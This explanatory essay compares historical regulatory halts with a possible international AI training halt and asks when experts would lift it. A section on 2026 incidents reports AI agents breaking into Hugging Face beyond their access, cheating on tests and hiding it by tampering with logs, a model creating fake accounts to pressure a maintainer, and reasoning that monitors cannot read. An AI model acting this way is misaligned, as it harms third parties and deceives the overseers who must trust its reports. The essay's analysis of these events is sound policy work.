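Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn what might make it dangerous. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) reports that the decision followed safety breaches at federal laboratories handling anthrax and bird flu. The halt did not cover privately funded research, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments while it lasted.

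CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes how the pause ended. A federal board of outside advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of the risks and benefits, and finished its recommendations in June 2016. Officials then spent another eighteen months, nearly half of the 38-month pause, turning the advice into rules. NIH resumed funding on 19 December 2017, the date of its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

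Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Officials instead required a procedure, much as at Asilomar, in which each risky proposal would be reviewed against eight criteria. One was that no safer method could answer the research question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter controls, objected that a researcher could always meet this criterion by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment could answer, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended.

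The pause hurt few people, but they were easy to identify. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a Wisconsin virologist whose bird flu work had helped start the controversy, already knew which experiments he would propose once funding resumed.

The restrictions came back after Covid-19, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident. In his executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with "insufficient levels of oversight". The order suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous. Universities had been preparing for different rules that were due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump gave officials 120 days to revise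 or replace those rules, but they took more than fourteen months.

The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. It covers any experiment with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of such work. Bhattacharya directs NIH, which ended the earlier pause.

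The policy creates an expert review body that can only advise on whether a borderline project falls outside the ban and cannot lift the ban itself. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban continues if the review changes nothing. Borderline projects stay suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so any official who is late with either prolongs the suspension.

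Under the policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report a dangerous experiment can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. The policy has no matching penalty for a university that abandons a harmless project. The FDA gave its local research boards similarly one-sided incentives by inspecting only their approvals.

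Some of the suspended work does look like a poor target. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch told Huxiu that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. None of this proves that the ban is a mistake overall. If it stopped even one experiment that would have started a pandemic, that benefit would far outweigh the loss of those tuberculosis projects.

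### Breast implants and blood donors

The FDA took far longer to lift two of its own bans. In January 1992 its commissioner, David Kessler, asked surgeons to stop using silicone gel breast implants. In April he limited them to women in clinical studies, mainly those who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery. Many women believed that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system, and thousands sued. Kessler restricted the implants because the manufacturers had not proved them safe, as the law required. He did not say that they caused these diseases.

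By 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, had reviewed the research and found no good evidence that silicone implants caused such diseases, though it did find that they often ruptured or became painfully hard. In October 2003 an FDA advisory panel voted 9 to 6 to let one manufacturer return to the general market. The agency overruled the panel and asked for more data on why implants broke and what happened to women when they did. It approved two manufacturers' implants in November 2006, more than fourteen years after the restriction began, and required the companies to follow tens of thousands of women for ten years.

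The second refusal is close to what the FDA's critics would predict. The main fear had faded and outside experts narrowly favoured approval, but officials still wanted more evidence, and few people pushed them to hurry. Women who wanted larger breasts could get implants filled with salt water, and in Carpenter's model an acceptable substitute reduces the political demand for a product.

The long review missed a danger. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which researchers later tied mainly to implants with a textured surface. The type of filling made little difference to this risk, though the fourteen-year argument had largely been about silicone gel.

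The ban on blood from gay men lasted longer still. In the early 1980s, donated blood infected thousands of Americans with HIV, many of whom had haemophilia and depended on blood products. In 1985 the FDA told blood banks to permanently refuse any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. A blood test for HIV became available the same year, but it missed recent infections, so the rule had a clear purpose.

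That purpose had weakened by about 2000, when a better test cut the period in which an infection could go undetected to less than two weeks. By then, a man who had last had sex with another man in 1980 posed no more risk as a donor than anyone else who tested negative. FDA advisers still voted 7 to 6 that year against relaxing the rule. In 2010 another federal advisory committee called the rule suboptimal but voted 9 to 6 to keep it. The FDA replaced the lifetime ban with a one-year wait in December 2015 and cut the wait to three months in April 2020. In May 2023 it dropped the separate rule for men who have sex with men and told blood banks to ask every donor the same questions about recent sexual behaviour.

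Of the seven cases, the ban on gay men donating blood fits the theory of blame asymmetry best. In 1992 a French court sent the former head of the country's transfusion centre to prison over blood products he knew were contaminated. No official faced anything comparable for turning away healthy donors. Gay men objected to the ban and were well organised, but their loss was mainly one of equal treatment. The patients who might have needed their blood did not know who had been turned away. When the pandemic closed blood drives in 2020 and the shortage became news, the FDA took only weeks to shorten the time gay men had to wait before donating.

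A more charitable reading is that the advisers were imposing a small loss on donors to avoid a small risk to patients who had no choice about receiving blood. That could justify a one-year wait, but it is hard to see how it justified excluding a man for life once the better test was in use.

### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan had 54 reactors. Operators shut each one for its routine inspection and then could not get permission to restart it. By May 2012 none was running, though no single order had closed them all. Two restarted that summer with the prime minister's approval, then closed again in 2013.

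Of the bodies in these cases, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took charge of restarts, most closely resembles a resumption body. It began work in September 2012, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Many people blamed the disaster on that ministry's closeness to the old regulator. The new authority's commissioners had strong reason to fear approving an unsafe reactor. In July 2013 they set tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, and operators had to show that each reactor met them.

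The commissioners did approve restarts, and the first reactor came back online under the new standards in August 2015. The authority had cleared 17 reactors by November 2024, when it formally rejected one for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath it. By early 2026, 15 of the 33 reactors that were still usable had restarted.

Even after the regulator cleared a reactor, governors and courts could delay or stop it. The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, passed its main safety review in December 2017 but did not restart until January 2026. The regulator caused part of the delay by barring the operator from running the plant between 2021 and 2023 over security lapses. But the governor of the prefecture did not consent until November 2025. The law does not require a governor's consent, but by custom operators do not restart without it. Elsewhere,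 a court stopped two reactors in 2016 that the regulator had approved.

Germany reacted to the same accident within days. The previous autumn, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors. On 14 March 2011 she suspended that decision for three months, and the seven oldest reactors shut down while experts carried out a safety review.

The experts reported in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been. By then Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission of politicians, academics, church leaders and others, which recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. Parliament voted for a phase-out on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. The oldest reactors never reopened, and the last three in the country closed in April 2023. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett uses the episode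 as a warning about temporary halts.

Even a finding that the reactors were safe might not have saved them. Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already legislated to end it, so the country had the kind of entrenched opposition that Berg thinks Asilomar escaped. Two weeks after the moratorium began, an election in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, put the Green party in a position to lead the state's government. The electricity companies were rich and well organised, but voters were angrier, and the companies eventually got only compensation, about €2.4 billion.

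### Why some halts ended sooner

| Halt | Who decided its fate | What they asked for | Who visibly lost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | The scientists themselves | Containment rules | The same scientists | 7 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX (United States) | The head of the FAA | A tested repair and new pilot training | Boeing and airlines | 20 months |
| Gain-of-function funding | Federal officials, with expert advice | A review procedure for each project | Virologists with experiments waiting | 38 months, but restrictions returned in 2025 |
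| Silicone breast implants | The FDA | Long-term data on disease and rupture | Manufacturers, surgeons and some women | 14 years |
| Blood from gay men | The FDA, with expert advice | Evidence that looser rules would keep HIV out | Gay and bisexual men | 30 years to the first easing, 38 to the end |
| Japan's reactors | A new regulator, then governors and courts | Proof that each reactor met new standards | Electricity companies and their customers | 4 years to the first restart under the new rules; more than half of usable reactors still shut in early 2026 |
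| Germany's oldest reactors | The chancellor and parliament | Nothing that would have reopened them | Electricity companies | Permanent |

Decision-makers lifted six of the seven halts at least in part, so bans are sometimes lifted. The table cannot show how often, because these are famous cases chosen to cover a range of outcomes, and a list of obscure ones might look quite different. Even if they were a random sample, six out of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 42% and nearly 100%. None of the decision-makers faced experts who put the chance of human extinction at around 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues report for AI.

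The halts that were lifted quickly also had several advantages at once, so it is impossible to say how much each one mattered. The 737 MAX had a specific fault to repair, a powerful company that wanted the repair approved, and one official who had to sign. If any of these had been missing, the grounding might have lasted much longer, but the table has no evidence on this.

The slow cases show that no single advantage is enough. A specific fix for donated blood was available by about 2000, but the lifetime ban lasted another fifteen years. Electricity companies in Japan and Germany lost billions and had lobbyists, yet most Japanese reactors stayed shut and the German ones never reopened. Organised losers seem to help most when the person they are lobbying can end the halt. Boeing needed to satisfy the FAA, whereas a Japanese electricity company had to satisfy the regulator, a governor and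 sometimes a judge.

Each extra consent can add considerable delay. If three bodies must agree, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of agreeing in any given year, the chance that all three agree that year is one in eight. Real bodies influence one another, so the arithmetic is only illustrative, but Kashiwazaki-Kariwa waited eight years after its main safety review. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires three consents to raise the training limit, from its technical body, the United States and China.

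Halts were also easier to lift when the people deciding did not demand proof of safety. At Asilomar and in the gain-of-function case, they let work resume once there were rules for doing it carefully. That condition is much easier to meet than showing that the danger is small, which is the main reason those halts could end while so much remained unknown. The condition can also be too easy to meet, as Lipsitch complained. Asilomar's precautions had the added advantage that scientists could test them by checking whether the weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory.

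Experts were responsible for much of the delay over implants and blood, the cases where fear of blame is the most plausible explanation. In Japan they shared responsibility with governors and judges. But only one halt became permanent, and politicians made that decision after technical experts had given a fairly reassuring report. A politician also reimposed limits on gain-of-function research, more than seven years after officials, on expert advice, had lifted the pause.

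## Whether experts in charge of an AI halt would ever lift it

No expert body has ever run an international halt on AI, so any forecast of how one would behave is an inference from how officials have acted in other fields and how people reacted when AI systems did damage in 2026.

### The argument about drug regulators, applied to AI

Most of the argument also applies to a resumption body, and parts of it are stronger there. Its first step was that both errors lead to deaths. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If better models would have led to treatments that prevented one death in twenty, each year of needless delay would result in 3 million deaths. That is at least 300 times the number of lives the FDA thought timolol could save in a year. Some of the benefit would come anyway, because researchers could keep using existing models.

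The second step was that nobody can name the victims of delay. They would be even harder to identify under an AI halt than under the FDA. Critics of the FDA could compare the United States with Britain, or with the forty countries that approved lithium first. Under a worldwide halt, no country would have the better models, so nobody could make that comparison. If a woman died of pancreatic cancer in 2035, neither her family nor the experts would know whether a model prevented by the halt would have found a treatment.

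The third step works best in its revised form, that people blame officials more for acts than for omissions. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, lifting the halt would be the act.

The experts' response to blame is harder to predict, because it is unclear whose blame would matter to them. The United States and China could recall the Director-General at any time, so he or she would have more to fear from those two governments than from newspapers. The Director-General's safest course might be to propose a higher limit if both governments wanted more powerful models, and to propose nothing if they disagreed.

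Experts might also keep the halt in place because they believe it is still needed. Governments would probably recruit them from among people who study the dangers of AI, many of whom think those dangers are extreme. If the experts refused for twenty years to lift the halt, outsiders could not easily tell whether conviction or fear of blame was the reason.

For these reasons, the body would probably demand more evidence than a neutral panel would. It would refuse permanently only if its experts gained nothing by lifting the halt, or if no evidence they could obtain would satisfy them.

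### Blame after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched about 10,000 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators the agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

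The intrusion did modest damage. It lasted about two and a half days, and the agents got into five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The reaction was much larger, and by early November OpenAI faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting separately (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

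California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, but a court could count many more violations. The state is also seeking any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

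Part of this story closely resembles lifting a halt too early. Nguyen and colleagues reconstruct the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On 5 July a monitoring system showed that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software tool. OpenAI made partial fixes over two days and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July. Critics now list the decision to resume among the company's failures. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until September, few people outside the company would have known about the delay or complained.

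That fits blame asymmetry, but critics were also judging OpenAI on how it had handled earlier warnings. A team inside the company had seen agents getting disallowed internet access on 26 May. Another alert came on 27 June, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. If an accident happened after a resumption body had spent years checking models, that body would have a much better defence.

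The blame also fell on a company, whereas a resumption body would be a public authority. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body whose tests went wrong the same month, is a closer match. AISI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The institute published an incident report, tightened its security and investigated why the model had behaved that way.

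Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) summarised the institute's account by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI models "went rogue". One article is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts who promptly report their own accident can direct much of the attention away from themselves. OpenAI was in a worse position partly because California accused it of obstructing the state's inquiry (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

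Nguyen and colleagues object to calling agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the managers who set the rules and ignored the alarms. Their objection fits Hood's account of blame. A resumption body that lifted a halt too early could also try blaming a "rogue" agent, but the excuse would be less convincing because the body's job would have been to keep dangerous models from being trained.

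### Catastrophes that leave nobody to assign blame

Blame can deter officials only if they expect someone to survive to blame them. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, includes this problem in the tendency to neglect rare and extreme risks, which he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 paper of the same name. He attributes the neglect partly to psychology, because people have no experience of such events to recall and grow numb when the number of possible victims is huge.

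The other cause is underdeterrence, in which the threat of punishment has too little effect. The article *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* applies the theory to hazards such as microbes from other planets. It explains that people deciding whether to take a risk can foresee that lawsuits, insurance and criminal penalties would stop working if a catastrophe destroyed the institutions behind them.

Suppose the body in charge of a halt could lift it in one of two ways. The first carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. The second carries a 1% chance of killing everybody, which is about 80 million expected deaths. An official who cared only about avoiding blame would choose the second, because nobody would be alive to blame them if it went wrong.

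Real officials would also fear for their own lives, but the risk to themselves is small compared with the risk to everyone else. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener mentions that the US government valued a statistical life at $7 million when assessing health rules. At that rate, a 1% chance of dying costs the official $70,000, while a 1% chance of everybody dying costs the world about $560 trillion. Conscience and love of family would make most experts far more careful than this calculation suggests. But then their own moral concern would be protecting the public, and fear of blame would add little.

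The return of Apollo 11 shows how a visible danger can take priority over an extreme one. NASA had agreed to quarantine the astronauts in case they brought back harmful microbes from the Moon. After the capsule landed in rough seas and began to heat up, the recovery team opened the hatch to get the men out, which released the air inside. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* interprets this as putting the safety of three celebrated people ahead of preventing an improbable catastrophe for everyone else. The team may well have been right, since the chance of dangerous Moon microbes was tiny. But it would have been much easier to blame someone for the deaths of three astronauts than for an epidemic that nobody could picture.

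Fear of blame therefore protects best against medium-sized accidents, which make the news but leave people alive to assign blame. A body that acted on this fear might insist that no AI agent ever break into another company's computers again, but give less thought to whether a very capable model was only pretending to cooperate. It might even lift the halt too early if several years passed without an embarrassing incident, which is nearly the opposite of what the FDA's critics would predict.

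But the protection may extend further than that. Critics can attack the body as soon as it lifts the halt, before any harm occurs. Small accidents may also have the same causes as large ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that the recent incidents "are our warning shots". If a tendency to cheat and conceal could lead to both break-ins and catastrophes, pressure to prevent break-ins would also give some protection against catastrophes.

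People don't always neglect rare dangers, either. The 2005 review cites research in which people sometimes exaggerated rare and dreaded risks while neglecting routine ones. But Wiener later argued that experts generally worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. If that holds for AI, the experts' own beliefs would probably do more than fear of hearings to keep a halt in place.

### Reasons a halt might never end

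In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a halt could continue indefinitely for reasons that have little to do with blame. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. Governments could ban AI outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or write rules too strict for anyone to satisfy.

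The estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it covers more than experts never lifting a ban. A ban that experts lifted after fifteen years would count, and so would rules like those on American nuclear power, which leave new plants legal but, by Barnett's account, have kept capacity roughly flat since 1990. The estimate also allows for the possibility that no halt ever begins, so Barnett would presumably give a halt that did begin a better chance of lasting ten years.

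#### Proof of safety

Barnett's strongest point is that safety may be impossible to prove. If a model might hide its aims even under close examination, passing tests cannot rule out the danger. Without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models, he doubts that developers could prove one safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries. In the earlier calculation, a panel with a high blame ratio never approved because of this same blind spot.

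Events since then have made the worry more concrete. The agents in OpenAI's test tried to conceal what they had done, although investigators found out. Hobbhahn also told senators that researchers had seen a model reason in language that was not entirely English and that humans could not fully understand. He said they had no reliable way to monitor such reasoning.

Experts do not have to demand proof, however. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors enforce it. For example, the limit could be a 1% existential risk per month, and companies could advance when they had a strong case that they would stay below it.

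A limit of this kind can be met, but the example of 1% a month is generous, because it adds up to about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective. Experts who feared blame could put the monthly risk at 2% where a neutral colleague would say 0.5%, and nobody could prove them wrong.

#### Stored-up computing power

Barnett also argues that lifting a halt becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Chips would keep getting cheaper while nobody could use them for large training runs. He estimates that the price of computation has halved every two or three years, so after ten years the same budget would buy 10 to 32 times as much. If the halt then ended, companies could suddenly train models far beyond any that researchers had studied. Governments would foresee this and hesitate to lift the halt, and the potential jump would grow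 with the delay.

That is a good argument against ending a halt overnight but a weaker one against loosening it slowly. The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, whatever they cost. If the experts doubled the limit, the largest legal run would only double, however cheap chips had become. But cheaper chips would let more people afford a run at the new limit or secretly exceed it.

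Better algorithms are a harder problem to solve, because they make AI more capable with the same number of operations. Barnett uses an estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which is the upper limit in the draft treaty. If algorithms kept improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research, the experts would have to keep lowering the limit just to stop the danger from growing, and they would rarely have reason to consider raising it.

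#### The record of other regulators

*Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) reports an argument from supporters of AI regulation that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", because it blocks good things as well as bad ones. Alexander's examples include the FDA, San Francisco's housing rules and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He writes that the commission has prevented any major nuclear accident since 1975, but only by blocking new plants until 2023. On this argument, if AI regulators behaved the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop, but the AI systems would be safe.

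Regulators often err towards caution, but not so reliably that anyone can predict a permanent refusal from their record. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, reactors that companies had begun earlier kept opening through the 1980s. The FDA was also not cautious about aducanumab or Vioxx.

Judging the case on its own details, Alexander does not expect an AI pause to last for decades. When he considers how easily governments have severely restricted other activities, such as building housing, his answer becomes "maybe". Barnett replied that housing is a poor comparison, because a city can restrict building on its own, while a ban on AI fails if even one country allows training.

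Barnett's better examples of lasting bans are the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Neither ban shut down a large industry, but a halt on frontier AI would hurt some of the richest companies in the world.

### Who would press for an end

In Carpenter's model, an agency reviews a product forever only if too few people demand it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That is about 150 times what the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing. Some of that spending would keep its value during a halt, because companies could use the data centres to run existing models, but much of the investment assumes that better models are coming.

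Investors would feel the loss from a halt immediately. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Shareholders could point to the fall in the share price without having to prove that a particular patient would have lived.

Commercial pressure to lift the halt might fade over time. Share prices would probably fall most in the first few days. Ten years later, companies would have written off their plans and researchers would have found other work. Firms that had learned to profit from existing models might favor a rule that kept out better ones. This is speculation, but Germany's electricity companies did eventually settle for compensation over the country's nuclear phase-out. The experts would probably face the strongest commercial pressure in the first few years, when they had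 the least evidence about safety.

Patients would have less influence than investors. The families who campaigned for Elevidys knew which drug they wanted, while patients under an AI halt could ask only for models that might one day help them. If patients organised, the experts could offer an exemption for medical AI. That might bring some cures sooner, but it would also satisfy one of the most sympathetic groups calling for an end to the whole halt.

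Governments would also complain about delay. Even at the September hearing about the Hugging Face attack, Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Joni Ernst warned that slowing down could help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said. But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Schmidt complained that Congress never investigated the FDA for delay, but members are already objecting to delay in AI before any halt exists.

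China joining the halt would answer Ernst's objection only until someone suspected China of cheating. *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, who predicts that pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it caught up. She also expects the pausing countries to quarrel, perhaps violently, over when to end it, and the public debate to stop reflecting the state of safety research.

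Countries could also leave, although the draft treaty discourages withdrawal. A body that always refused to raise the limits would keep its power only while both governments preferred the halt to the alternatives. Its members would know this and might raise the limits a little to preserve the agreement.

A halt could also end without anyone voting to lift it. Barnett put the cost of 10^24 operations at about $1 million in 2023. If that cost kept halving every two or three years, it would fall to between $1,000 and $10,000 by 2043, which a hobbyist could afford. He calculates that even an international hardware ban that raised hardware prices by 1,000% might delay this by only about a decade.

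He concludes that keeping a ban for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Alexander thinks this fear is misplaced, because voters would turn against the ban once it interfered with their laptops. On either view, the experts' incentives would matter less as computing became cheaper.

### When each outcome is likely

The conditions in this table are judgements drawn from the evidence on other regulators and halts.

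| Outcome | What would make it likely | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts loosen the halt within a few years | They only have to check specific precautions, both governments want better models, and AI companies are still lobbying | Recombinant DNA, the 737 MAX |
| Experts keep it for decades | They want near-certainty that models have no hidden aims, small accidents keep happening, and existing models satisfy most users | Silicone implants, blood from gay men |
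| Governments bypass the experts and end it | One side suspects the other of cheating, or new leaders on both sides want it gone | None among the seven halts |
| The halt becomes permanent | Governments support it for generations and can detect cheap, hidden training | Germany's oldest reactors |

Under ordinary career incentives, the experts would probably wait years longer than a neutral panel to lift the halt. They might never vote to lift it, since governments or cheap computing could end it first. The halt seems unlikely to last forever, because the experts would have to keep refusing to lift it, both governments would have to keep accepting their refusal, and enforcement would have to keep working. If each of these three conditions had an independent 90% chance of lasting through any given decade, the halt would have about a 73% chance of surviving one decade and a 21% chance of surviving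 five.

The chances that the experts would lift the halt would depend heavily on accidents. If a secretly trained model killed several hundred people, the experts could hardly propose a higher limit for years afterwards, whatever their own tests showed. After twenty years without such an accident, they might have to explain to a new generation of politicians why the halt was still necessary.

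## When keeping the ban is the right decision

A thirty-year halt would not by itself show that the experts who kept it in place were biased. It would be evidence of bias only if someone who gave equal weight to harm from lifting the halt too early and harm from keeping it too long would have lifted it sooner. If lifting it could cause enough harm, that person would also keep it in place.

### When blame makes no difference

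Suppose that lifting the halt too early could kill everyone, about 8 billion people, while keeping it needlessly would cause 8 million deaths. A delay of just under three years would cause that many at the earlier illustrative rate of 3 million needless deaths a year. The harm H is then a thousand times the benefit B. The approval threshold, B / (B + rH), is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, for a neutral panel and 1/20,001, or about 0.005%, for a panel with a blame ratio of 20.

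Blame changes the decision only if the probability of harm lies between those two figures. At 1% both panels keep the halt, and at 0.001% both lift it. At 0.05%, lifting the halt would lead to 4 million expected deaths and keeping it would lead to 8 million, so the neutral panel lifts it and the other panel does not. Keeping the halt at that level of risk would be a terrible mistake, but a critic would have to show that the risk was below 0.1% before accusing the experts of making it.

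Nobody is close to showing that lifting the AI halt would cause fewer deaths than keeping it. At the 10% chance of extinction that many experts reportedly give, lifting the halt would cause 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 7 million from keeping it.

Tests might not bring the estimate down far enough either. The neutral panel needed four passes in the earlier example of repeated tests. With these stakes it needs ten, and the panel with a blame ratio of 20 needs fifteen. If 1% of dangerous models pass every test, neither panel ever lifts the halt.

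### The value of keeping the choice open

The formula also leaves out an advantage of waiting. Officials who keep a halt this year can still lift it next year, but if they lift it and a model escapes or its code spreads, they may be unable to undo the decision.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what that difference is worth in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental policy, uses the example of a forest whose plants might contain valuable genetic information. A government that clears the forest for farming cannot get the plants back. If it waits, it can find out what they are worth and still clear the forest later if they are worth little. Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later with better information.

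Suppose advanced AI, if safe, would bring benefits worth 1 in the next decade and 9 after that. If it is dangerous, it would cause harm of 1,000. The chance that it is dangerous is 0.5%, and a decade of research under the halt would show for certain whether it is.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never lift the halt | 0 |
| Lift it now | 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then lift it | 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 3.96 |
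| Wait ten years, then lift it only if research shows that AI is safe | 0.995 × 9 = 8.96 |

Lifting the halt now is much better than never lifting it, and a simple comparison of benefits and harms would include only those two options. But waiting for the research is better still, because it gives up about 1 in benefits and avoids an expected harm of 5. That 5, the difference between the last two rows, is the option value. If waiting will settle the question, B in the threshold formula is only the benefit lost during the wait (1) rather than all the benefit AI would ever bring (10), so the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.1%.

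*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. People who learn more can always do what they would have done anyway. But waiting can still be the wrong choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) corrected an economist who had confused the value of the information with the overall benefit of waiting. If the risk in the example were 0.05%, the information would be worth 0.5, but the delay would still cause a loss of about 1.

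People seem to respond to this incentive even without the threat of blame. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that volunteers making investment decisions took positions that were easier to reverse when they expected better information later. So a panel that delays lifting a halt while useful research is under way may simply be acting sensibly.

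### When waiting stops being worth it

Waiting has option value only if we might learn something in the meantime. If the decade of research had only a 10% chance of exposing a real danger, waiting would avoid an expected harm of 0.5 but cause a loss of about 1. At a 0.5% risk, waiting a decade is worthwhile only if research has at least a 20% chance of exposing the danger.

A halt on training could push research below that level, because some of the most informative experiments would be illegal. Fisher and Hanemann separate cases where people can learn without going ahead from cases where they cannot. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil worth extracting. When learning requires drilling, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development, but not necessarily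 for full development, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. Large training runs for safety evaluations, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could allow, would serve much the same purpose as those wells.

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about how fast it should be adopted. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators discover harms by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that Gans's argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout. That exception covers the accidents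 a halt is supposed to prevent, so his argument supports letting people keep using existing models much more strongly than it supports training more dangerous ones.

Waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government cannot recover money it spends on cutting emissions, but also cannot reverse the warming caused by delay. When both choices cause permanent losses, irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer either.

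It can be rational to take fewer precautions today even when people expect to learn more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product that might be toxic, with damage that grows as people use more of it. The prospect of better science justifies using less now only under fairly restrictive conditions. In one standard version of the model, it justifies this only for people who would accept a coin toss that doubled or halved everything they consume, which many people would refuse. The model fits harms that build up gradually, such as job losses, better than it fits a single catastrophe.

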